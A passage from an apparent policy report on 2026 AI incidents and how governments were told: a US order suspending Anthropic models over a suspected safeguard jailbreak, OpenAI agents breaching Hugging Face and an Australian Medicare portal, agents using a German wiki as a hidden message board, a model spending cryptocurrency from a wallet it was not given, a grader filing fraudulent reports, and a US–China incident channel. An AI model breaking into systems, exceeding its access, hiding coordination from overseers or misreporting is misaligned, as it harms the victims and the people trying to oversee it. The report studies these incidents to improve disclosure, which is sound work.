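On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 publicly three days earlier, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to a company post quoted in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

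Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak of the safeguard meant to stop people from using Fable 5 to find software flaws. It said the government had given no specific details. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that a US official confirmed the order and that Anthropic considered the problem narrow.

According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026), the order did not require a general shutdown. But SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no easy way to sort its customers by nationality. An online service may know a user's email address and payment card without knowing her nationality. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, and asked Amazon's cloud service to do the same in every region.

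The government had a serious argument for acting quickly. A model that finds software flaws is useful to defenders and attackers alike, and if its safeguard fails, anyone with an account can use it to attack. Waiting for a full written analysis would have left the model exposed. Officials may also have had good reason not to describe the jailbreak in a letter. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so a rule that applied only abroad would have left a gap.

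Anthropic called the order a "misunderstanding" and warned that applying the same standard to every developer would practically halt the release of new models (LBC (2026)). The UK institute's testers also found ways past OpenAI's safeguards, which gives the warning some support. But those findings don't show how dangerous this jailbreak was, which depends on what Fable 5 would do once a user got past the safeguard and how much better it was at those tasks than models already available to attackers.

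SiliconANGLE reports that the order covered citizens of allied countries. That would include British staff of the UK institute, whose government had tested the original Mythos in April. Foreign companies that had begun using the models to look for flaws in their own systems would also have lost access to them.

Access returned after about 18 days, a delay that a research project can tolerate but that is long in an emergency. If the agent in the hospital case had run on Mythos 5, a British engineer at the developer could not have used the model during that time to reproduce the failure, even if she knew its behaviour best.

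### Separating safety from other business

| Question | Department of Defense dispute | June order |
|---|---|---|
| Who spoke for each side? | Michael and Amodei, until Hegseth and Trump intervened | The Commerce Department and Anthropic |
| What triggered the break? | Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms by a deadline | A suspected jailbreak |
| What information did the other side receive? | Contract drafts and explanations of Claude's limits | An order without specific details, according to Anthropic |
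| What protected the sender? | Little; the department cited Anthropic's questions and public statements against it | No known promise to keep safety reports out of export decisions |
| Who could suspend contact? | The president and the defence secretary, subject to the courts | The Commerce Department, though Anthropic extended the cut to Americans |

Developers had the least protection when they asked about military use of their models, which is where a safety channel would need it most. In his risk assessment, Michael counted it against Anthropic that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. He later traced this to one executive's comment to a software supplier. Amodei had already told the department that the company had no objection to that use. Michael also complained that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later said he was referring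 to the company's suggestion that officials call it when they needed an exception to one of its limits. Given this history, a developer's lawyer may tell engineers not to ask the military how a model is performing.

The government only partly separated safety contact from procurement, as the stop-work orders and the Mythos briefings show. Safety contact is harder to separate from export control because the Commerce Department issues export orders and houses CAISI. A developer that reports a jailbreak to CAISI is therefore telling the department that could restrict its model. Putting the two functions in different departments would not remove the risk, since a president can direct both.

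Lin's court reversed the wider ban within a month, but that remedy depended on American law and on a company with the money to sue. A foreign testing body that lost access under the June order would have had no contract with the US government that it could enforce.

These two cases show that disputes over contracts and trade can put pressure on contact between developers and governments. But because both involve the same developer and government within four months, they can't show how often that pressure cuts off contact, and a disagreement that officials settled privately would have left no lawsuit to study. The June order is also the weaker example of a dispute unrelated to that contact, because developers and testing bodies are supposed to discuss problems such as failed safeguards.

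## AI incidents of 2026 and how governments were told

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health statistics portal. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the government in September. The company had no agreed channel for contacting the government, so it reported the breach to a mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public.

Other developers had incidents in 2026. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations dating back to April. Meta and Google had incidents involving Irregular, a firm that tests AI models. When an outside tester holds the logs, it can learn of an incident before the developer does, and each may expect the other to warn the victim.

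### How long the news took

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's own dates for the attack on Hugging Face. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* is the fullest record of the Australian breach and draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages that a minister released in parliament on 23 November. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes several smaller cases, including one in which a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet its testers had not given it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about agents that had turned a public website into a message board.

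| Incident | Event | Developer knew | Affected party learned | A government learned | Public learned | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 10–13 July | 20 July | Detected the attack itself; heard of OpenAI's role by 21 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 10 September | 24 September | OpenAI in private, Australia's prime minister in public |
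| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents and the German wiki | Unknown | Weeks before the public | Unknown | Unknown | By 7 September | Reuters |
| OpenAI agents on US government websites | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 25 September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI model and the cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | Unknown | Unknown | By 16 October | OpenAI |
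| OpenAI model and a government's hospital-bed data | June | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 16 October | OpenAI |
| UK institute's cyber test of OpenAI models | Began in July | August, nine days after the test began | Unknown | The institute ran the test | Unknown | UK institute |

In the British case, a government body was running the test, so it had to tell the developer, whereas in the other cases the developer told the government.

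Three of the OpenAI cases have dates for when the company noticed the incident and when it first told someone outside. In all three, OpenAI took longer to notice the incident than it then took to tell someone. A fast channel would have removed only the second delay, which was the shorter one.

### Hugging Face speaks first

In late May, well before the attack, a team at OpenAI noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after an outage, the company opened a security incident, closed the route it knew about and later restarted its tests. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling that incident did not realise that agents had been leaving messages for one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's technical report that OpenAI missed several such warnings and failed to act on them.

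The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems on the weekend of 11 July. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The company published what it knew on 16 July. By then it had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement but could not name a culprit, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

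OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The next day its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face, and on 21 July the company publicly admitted its role. In its first statement, OpenAI said that its own security team had discovered the activity (OpenAI, 2026). According to a Reuters report summarised by Paganini (2026), OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and the FBI had been alerted. The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI's own systems raised the alarm, but three days after Hugging Face had published its notice.

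A hotline would not have helped Hugging Face that week, because a victim has to know who attacked it before it can contact them. A public notice can reach a culprit the victim can't identify, and this one probably helped OpenAI's investigators make the connection within a day. In the hospital case, B could likewise publish a description of the intrusion and wait for a developer to recognise it, but that would also tell criminals that its hospitals are vulnerable.

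Once the two companies were talking, they quickly settled the question of intent. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said on the day of OpenAI's admission that he strongly believed there had been no malice. Hugging Face's own records soon supported OpenAI's account. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A government might be harder to persuade, since it would also have to consider whether a foreign intelligence service had staged the accident.

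OpenAI then had to find out what else its agents had accessed. On 28 July it said that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face attack, and a few more accounts during other evaluations. It said it had found nothing else as severe, and promised to keep telling the services' owners directly. Two weeks later its reviewers recorded the Medicare breach.

Press coverage forced OpenAI to discuss the German wiki publicly. Satter, the Reuters reporter, wrote that the company did so only after Reuters had published its story, and did not immediately explain why it had waited. OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting this kind of behaviour. That was fair, but the lack of a standard did not prevent OpenAI from contacting the people who ran the site.

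### Ninety-seven days in Australia

An internal OpenAI research model got past restrictions on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI had assigned the model to research public spending on medicines, and it lacked the safeguards built into the company's public products. The model turned to the Medicare portal after a health agency's website blocked its access to non-public data. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said that the files held aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its review had found no sign of access to patient records.

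OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, during the review it had begun after the Hugging Face attack, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). It then waited a month, and explained the delay by saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

At 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, Australian time, OpenAI's security team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email described a "security vulnerability", outlined what the model had read and written, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. It was a fairly good technical report, but OpenAI had sent it to an inbox that outside researchers normally use to report flaws. Staff did not find it until Friday afternoon, during what they call a daily sweep.

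They began checking the report on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday, with help from specialists who test the agency's defences. They rated the incident's impact "low". That evening they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. On Thursday their own agency's head of information security, Garrett McDonald, briefed advisers to Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services.

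Gallagher's office told the prime minister's office on Saturday 19 September. That afternoon one of her staff sent McDonald a text message asking whether anyone had involved Australia's AI Safety Institute, which had opened early that year. Nobody had, and the staff member suggested involving it by Monday, because people would ask when the institute had been told.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach to reporters on 24 September, Australian time, while attending the UN General Assembly in New York. By Australian dates, the 97 days since the intrusion divide as follows.

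| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI checked the facts | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| The news moved from the mailbox to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| The government investigated and prepared to go public | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

The email came 83 days after the breach, by either American or Australian dates. The figure usually quoted, 84 days, runs from 18 June, the American date of the breach, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email.

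If OpenAI had written to Australia on the day it recorded the breach, the notice would have arrived 29 days earlier, but the intrusion would still have been 54 days old. Sending the notice to a better address might have saved most of another week. The nine days inside the Australian government are easy to overlook because Albanese directed his criticism at the company, calling both the delay and the manner of the notice unacceptable.

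OpenAI and the Australian government already had people who could have taken a call about the breach. OpenAI had an Australian team, which the Signals Directorate contacted the day after it heard about the breach. Services Australia had a round-the-clock security centre, but nobody had agreed that the team and the centre should contact each other. A government can name a round-the-clock contact point for AI developers, like those under the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, without waiting for a treaty.

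The "low" rating is harder to fix. It was defensible on technical grounds, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, later called the impact "relatively minor". But a foreign company's agent had entered a government system without permission. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) suggests this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Albanese raised it with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Staff who grade incidents only by damage will rank such a case below an ordinary theft of customer records. Karson and Koh's narrow definition of an AI incident would have excluded the Medicare breach from an incident channel.

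Officials also worried about publicity. On 18 September one of Gallagher's staff read that OpenAI had just disclosed six other incidents and intended to publish future reports within six or twelve business days. The staff member asked McDonald whether the Medicare breach would be among them. McDonald later wrote that he would seek a promise from OpenAI to publish nothing without Australia's agreement. This reversed the usual sender protection, because the receiver wanted to limit what the sender published so that the government would not learn from OpenAI's website that the breach was public.

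### The hearing in Sydney

OpenAI published an apology on 29 September. Albanese responded that the company had been constructive and open with the government since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). On 6 October, after Altman declined to appear, a parliamentary committee on AI questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, in Sydney. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

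Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had waited because it "wanted to understand more of the facts". He said it had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. Its caution was reasonable, since a mistaken first notice can embarrass the sender and alarm the receiver needlessly. But OpenAI could have sent two sentences in August saying that one of its agents had probably entered the portal and that details would follow. Services Australia could then have taken the portal offline a month earlier.

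First accounts of an incident can change. In September, Marles described the agents' visits to three other Australian websites as entirely normal. By the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had obtained data, some of it non-public, from at least five federal and state government sites. A government that wants early notices has to accept that some will need correcting, because a sender that expects a correction to be taken as an admission of wrongdoing will wait until it is sure before sending one.

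Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. This is the best argument for leniency toward companies that report breaches. It also reflects badly on the portal's defences, and Albanese wanted the government's investigation to find out why its systems had missed the intrusion.

OpenAI promised to notify affected parties immediately in future, to send regular updates, and to review its agents' tests back to November 2025. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), the company said it would welcome compulsory reporting, which Australia was considering. A large developer gives up less than a small one by supporting such a rule, because it can more easily afford to comply. OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day on its review, with about 7,000 dedicated chips, and few of its smaller competitors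 could afford to search their own records on that scale.

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites. He said it would have told the government "within a matter of days or sooner" if it had. Anthropic's own breaches went back to April, and it disclosed them at the end of July. Whether it met Orr's standard depends on when it discovered the breaches and when it first contacted the three organisations.

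### The price of owning up

OpenAI's admission on 21 July brought demands from several parts of the American government within two weeks. On 31 July, the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked for a briefing and complained that the company had failed to stop its models in real time. On 4 August, a group of State Attorneys General (2026) told OpenAI to preserve its records because it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws.

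Eight days after that letter, OpenAI had a record of the Medicare breach. A cautious lawyer would have had good reason to delay any further admission, since an email to the Australian government could become evidence in an American court. OpenAI gives a different reason for the delay, and the order of events alone can't show that the letter had any effect. Australia later gave the company a similar reason for caution by setting up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether the breach was a crime.

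OpenAI first described the agents' message board on 5 August at Black Hat, a conference for security specialists. Representative Greg Casar wrote to the company on 10 August with questions and a request for the logs. OpenAI replied three weeks later and referred him to the conference presentation. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and noted that OpenAI had not released the logs.

OpenAI had a reason to withhold the logs, since records of a successful intrusion can teach others how to repeat it. It could have shown them to a few officials in confidence, as developers already do with unreleased models at CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. But those arrangements cover tests, and nobody had extended them to accidents.

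Staying silent also had consequences. By early September, after the wiki story, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) was writing to Altman about a "more sprawling and significant campaign" than OpenAI had previously disclosed. A company that reports late faces the original complaint and a second one about concealment. It will weigh that against the chance that nobody finds out, which Kwon admitted was considerable in the Medicare case.

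### A question for Beijing

An AI system can also cause trouble between governments without breaking into a computer network. In September 2026, CNN reported on an AI-written US military report about a Chinese ship. The account is disputed, and its importance depends on whether the report was wrong and whether any commander was prepared to rely on it. It is safer to treat the episode as an illustration of a problem than as a proven near miss.

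When software describes a Chinese ship's behaviour, American analysts can compare the description with radar tracks and photographs. They may still need Beijing to explain what the ship was doing. China's defence ministry could settle the matter if it answered before a commander acted, but the existing telephone link between the two ministries is too slow for urgent calls. China would also have a reason to deny an accurate report, so its answer would be more useful if it included something the Americans could check, such as the ship's next port or the purpose of a manoeuvre. Asking would also reveal which ship the Americans were watching.

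### What the responses changed

OpenAI's own review did the most to change who heard about incidents. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that on 25 September the company said it had notified dozens of organisations, including governments, universities and public agencies. Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) covered its disclosure about American agencies the same day. By the Sydney hearing, the number of organisations had passed 100. Most of these notices concerned old events, so they informed more people but didn't show that OpenAI had become quicker to report incidents.

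A disclosure framework that OpenAI introduced in mid-September may have sped up its reporting. Any employee can flag a case of misbehaviour and request publication, but technical staff decide whether to publish it (ITPro, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). Before then, the company had often waited until it could report several cases together. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first batch. By 16 October, the company's page listed 19 incidents, the latest from 6 October. OpenAI disclosed that incident within ten days, much faster than the earlier three months, but it involved an automated grader inside the company, so OpenAI did not have to find an outside victim or risk offending a foreign government.

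The framework is also a poor way to reach a particular government, because OpenAI generally withholds the names of affected parties to protect them. One of the October reports describes a model that took 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website, but the report does not name the country. A health ministry reading the report would not know whether to check its own servers unless OpenAI had also written to the ministry privately.

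According to the same report, an automated grader reviewed the model's work but did not consistently flag the behaviour as a problem. The grader in the 6 October incident tried to file fraudulent reports about its findings. OpenAI uses AI models to search its records for past incidents, so some of the 54-day silences of 2026 may have been longer than anyone has noticed yet.

Outside investigators made the account of the Hugging Face incident more credible but did not speed up disclosure. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI agents, to examine its models' behaviour. Their 91-page analysis came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report. OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A narrow scope is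 normal for a study finished in about a month, and OpenAI had promised that the two groups would publish the terms of their work. But the Medicare breach fell three weeks outside that window. OpenAI already had a record of the breach when the analysis appeared, and Australia did not learn of it until fifteen days later.

An evaluator who worked inside the company all year would have no such window. Dario Amodei proposed this arrangement on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to taking in outside evaluators. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Of all the responses, this one could do the most to shorten the longest delay, because an evaluator with access to the monitoring systems might spot an escaped agent before the company's managers understood what they were seeing. Whether a government would hear sooner depends on the evaluator's contract.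 If evaluators need the company's permission to contact anyone outside, they will shorten the 54-day delay but not the 29-day one. Even an evaluator who may contact the US government freely might have no authority to contact the Australian government.

On 29 September, the day OpenAI apologised to Australians, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Legal force would not make it more useful in an emergency, because auditors check whether a company follows its procedures, usually some time after the event. An auditor could usefully check whether those procedures include a list of foreign contact points. But Australia did not sign the accord, so a company that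 left it off the list would not be breaking a promise to Australia.

The European Union responded with requests for information. Its AI Act gives it more legal power over developers than Australia had. The European Commission can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and fine them for refusing or giving false answers, so its requests are likely to get fuller replies than Casar's letter did. But the Commission has to know enough to ask, and it could not have requested records of the Medicare breach in June and July, because OpenAI had not yet noticed it. From 12 August, a broad enough question about unauthorised access might have uncovered the breach within days, and the Commission would then have had to decide whether to tell the Australian government.

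## The US–China channel for AI incidents since September 2026

During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington for a summit with President Trump, the United States and China agreed to set up a contact channel for AI incidents. Australia's prime minister announced the Medicare breach during the same visit. OpenAI and the Australian government had lacked such a channel. The US and Chinese governments each described their agreement in a few lines, and by mid-November neither had said publicly who would answer a message or what would justify sending one.

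### Talks in New York and Washington

The agreement came out of trade negotiations. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Their teams discussed AI the same day, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out export controls on chips, and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept. Sheehan, like MacCarthy and Schonander, had advised Washington to keep chips out of the AI talks.

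US and Chinese delegations finished their talks in Washington on 23 September. The next day He Yadong, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry, said they had held their first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism. Officials from the two countries had already discussed AI outside that mechanism, in Geneva in May 2024. In the remarks reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), he gave AI one sentence, after tariffs, two new trade and investment bodies and an extension of the trade truce, and did not mention an incident channel.

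Xi sounded more worried about AI than Trump did. Xi said in Washington that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A warning channel was probably easier for him to accept than a limit on what developers may build, because it does not slow them down.

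### What each government published

The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own text the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. On Monday, China's commerce ministry added some details, which Global Times reported.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September | Chinese commerce ministry, 28 September |
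|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment | He and Bessent would establish it, and had already held the first session |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same | The same |
| Next session | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" | Before the end of November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |

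Apart from the name of the technology, the first two texts match almost word for word. This is an improvement on May, when Bessent's and the Chinese foreign ministry's accounts of the Beijing summit had little in common. Vaddi, the former White House arms control official, counted it a success when both governments' accounts of a meeting contained the same sentence, and the accounts of the September summit share several.

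The shared sentences commit the governments to little, however. The dialogue is for exchanging views, which both sides could do by reading out prepared remarks. The governments had only agreed to create the channel, and neither text sets a date for opening it or obliges anyone to use it.

The governments disagree about what to call the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence", or SI, because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake". The White House wrote that both sides had agreed to use his term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). But China's government used "AI" in its own text. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun also used "AI" at a briefing on 28 September, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Beijing may have agreed only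 that Washington could use Trump's term in its own documents.

The difference could matter if the governments argue about what the channel covers. Outside the Trump administration, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people, so a literal reading of the American text could exclude the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. Trump uses the word for AI in general, so officials are unlikely to read it literally in good faith, but an official who did not want to report an incident could use the literal reading as an excuse.

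At the same briefing, a reporter asked Guo whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. He answered that the United Nations should remain the main channel for that. China has told other countries that AI rules should not be left to a few powers, and that position would be harder to defend if China treated a two-country dialogue as the place to make them.

At the summit, the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, China's foreign ministry said, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither government has explained whether an accident with a military AI system would be handled through that arrangement or through the AI channel. A question about an AI-written report on a Chinese ship, for example, could fall under either.

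### Trade officials in charge

The State Department or the Pentagon could have led the dialogue for the United States. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department normally handles AI. Leadership went instead to Bessent and He, who are responsible for tariffs, investment and rare earths.

This has practical advantages. The trade teams were already on their eighth round of consultations, so AI became a topic in meetings that both presidents wanted to continue. The leaders of the two teams also have comparable standing, which avoids a mismatch like the one in Geneva. And a quarrel over Taiwan may be less likely to halt the dialogue, since trade talks were not among those China broke off over Taiwan in 2022.

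The arrangement leaves the dialogue more exposed to trade disputes. The September summit extended the trade truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses and the trade teams stop meeting, the officials responsible for AI will stop meeting too.

Including AI in the trade talks also makes it easier to use as leverage. China's commerce ministry listed the consensus on AI among the outcomes of that round, along with the tariff arrangements. Bessent's proposal of 20 September left out chip controls, but the same two delegations deal with export restrictions elsewhere on their agenda. A Chinese negotiator could hold back incident notices to get a concession on chips without raising chips in the AI dialogue.

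Neither lead official runs a body that tests models. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, and Bessent runs the Treasury. This need not be a problem for a dialogue, since Bessent can bring whomever he likes. In an emergency, though, a warning from an American developer might have to go from CAISI to the Treasury and then to He's office before it reached a Chinese engineer.

### Bessent's speech of 10 November

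Bessent gave his fullest description of the channel at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York, a week before he left for China. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the governments to compare how they evaluate and test advanced models before release, and how they keep human judgment in command.

According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Bessent said that a government whose models were involved in a serious incident could use the channel to warn the other promptly. Unlike the September texts, this implies a threshold for notification, since the incident must be "serious", although he did not say where the threshold lies. It also adds that the warning would come from the country that developed the model, which is sensible because the developer there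 has the logs.

But a model's origin doesn't always determine who controls it. Many leading Chinese models are free to download, so a criminal in a third country could run one on rented American servers and attack a Chinese hospital. Beijing would know who trained the model, and Washington could find out who rented the servers. Bessent's description doesn't indicate which government should send the warning.

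His plan to compare testing methods is close to what Sheehan proposed, and it would face restrictions in both countries. China's commerce and science ministries have proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to the export-control catalogue, partly to address the risk that AI could escape control or spread improperly. The ministries said the change would still allow normal international exchanges, but a Chinese laboratory might ask for official permission before showing Americans how it tests a model. An American laboratory must already consider export law.

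China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that he called for the two countries to make cooperation the main theme of their relations and to manage their differences. He mentioned science and technology, trade and cultural ties as areas for more cooperation. Chinese state media responded more coolly. A China Daily editorial on 12 November supported dialogue on AI but accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation while restricting high-tech exports to China.

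### The chip rule and the Shenzhen meeting

Four days after that editorial, the US Commerce Department tightened the restrictions with an interim rule. The rule increased scrutiny of processor exports to several countries and limited Chinese companies' ability to use advanced chips remotely, for instance by renting computing power in data centres outside China. It followed a scandal over the alleged smuggling of Nvidia's chips to China.

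Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so Bessent's department had drafted the restrictions while he was preparing the dialogue. A Chinese official might reasonably doubt that the AI talks were separate from the chip dispute. But an official who handles both can time a restriction to do the least harm to the talks and can explain it to He in person.

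China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the matter. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. China called the talks "positive and constructive" and said the two sides had pledged to cooperate more on AI and drug control and to develop an action plan for stable relations. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that the United States had not yet published its own account of the meeting.

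Other contact continued. Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade* reports that farm officials from the two countries met in Beijing the following Monday and Tuesday. China also extended its suspension of some export controls on goods with military uses until 27 January 2027, according to VietnamPlus' *Trung Quốc kêu gọi Mỹ "duy trì sự phát triển ổn định"*. The suspension would otherwise have ended that week, and letting it end would have been an easy way to retaliate.

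The trade framework thus survived a serious dispute over chips, at least for a few weeks. This is encouraging for the AI dialogue but doesn't show that Beijing values it. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Chinese leaders see Trump as their best hope of stopping further export controls, which would give them reason to keep every kind of contact with him open. Leaving an incident channel in place also takes Beijing little effort before the channel carries any messages. Breaking off a working channel would be a stronger protest, because the government doing so would give up something useful.

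### An agreement about military AI

On 20 November, after returning from Asia, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he presented the agreement as one of the trip's main achievements.

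Bessent's two phrases describe different rules. If humans must take part in any military decision, an air-defence system could not choose its own targets. If they need only take part in major actions, a commander could approve an operation in the morning and let the weapons select targets for the rest of the day. Later in the interview he said that no major operation should be "launched" without a human, which fits the second rule better. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, raises the same problem, noting that the US administration has not explained how much human involvement would be enough.

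China's foreign ministry gave a more general account, saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. It did not mention limits on weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* confirms that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
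|---|---|---|
| Subject | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Military decisions or major military actions, according to Bessent |
| American account | Written statement | Television interview |
| Chinese account | The same commitment to human control | Human control of AI in general |

The Shenzhen understanding would cover far more than the Lima one, but the evidence for it is weaker. Bessent was in a position to know what the presidents said, and the Chinese account does not contradict him. Xi may have agreed to the principle in conversation and left his officials to publish a more cautious version. Or Xi may have spoken about human control in general, as he had in Washington, and Bessent took this as a commitment about armies.

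Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an opponent does. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Humans would then be involved in every decision but change few of them. The United States is moving in the same direction. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

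Trump's remarks about the meeting do not make the agreement much clearer. He told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", and told Fox News that both wanted moderate regulations for safety. At the APEC summit, he had said that the United States opposed any form of "globalist regulation" of AI. These statements are compatible if he meant rules that each country writes for itself, but he has not said which rules he meant.

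In the CNBC interview Bessent also called Chinese models dangerous and said that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from them. That claim is hard to reconcile with the intrusions of the previous summer, in which the agents belonged to American developers. It could also discourage Chinese reports, because an official in Beijing deciding whether to admit that a Chinese model had caused an accident would know that the American in charge of the dialogue already blamed Chinese models for such attacks.

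### Where the channel stood at the end of November

The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. The newspaper reported that the two teams had been working on the agenda, participants and topics, partly in person and partly online. Neither government has publicly confirmed that the session took place.

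People could disagree about what would count as keeping the promise. In September The Korea Times took the "next exchange" to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. If that is right, the governments met their deadline on 19 November. But Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, still described the dialogue as set for November when it published a commentary by Gilad Abiri on the 24th. The preparations that United Daily News describes would also make little sense if the session had already happened.

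The channel is further behind. Bessent was still describing a plan when he spoke on 10 November, and neither government has since announced that anyone is answering messages. For now, a warning would have to go through embassies, the computer emergency teams, or a call between officials who already know each other, as before September. Vice-Premier He and Bessent now know each other well enough to make such a call, which is a real gain, but a vice-premier is a poor substitute for a desk staffed overnight.

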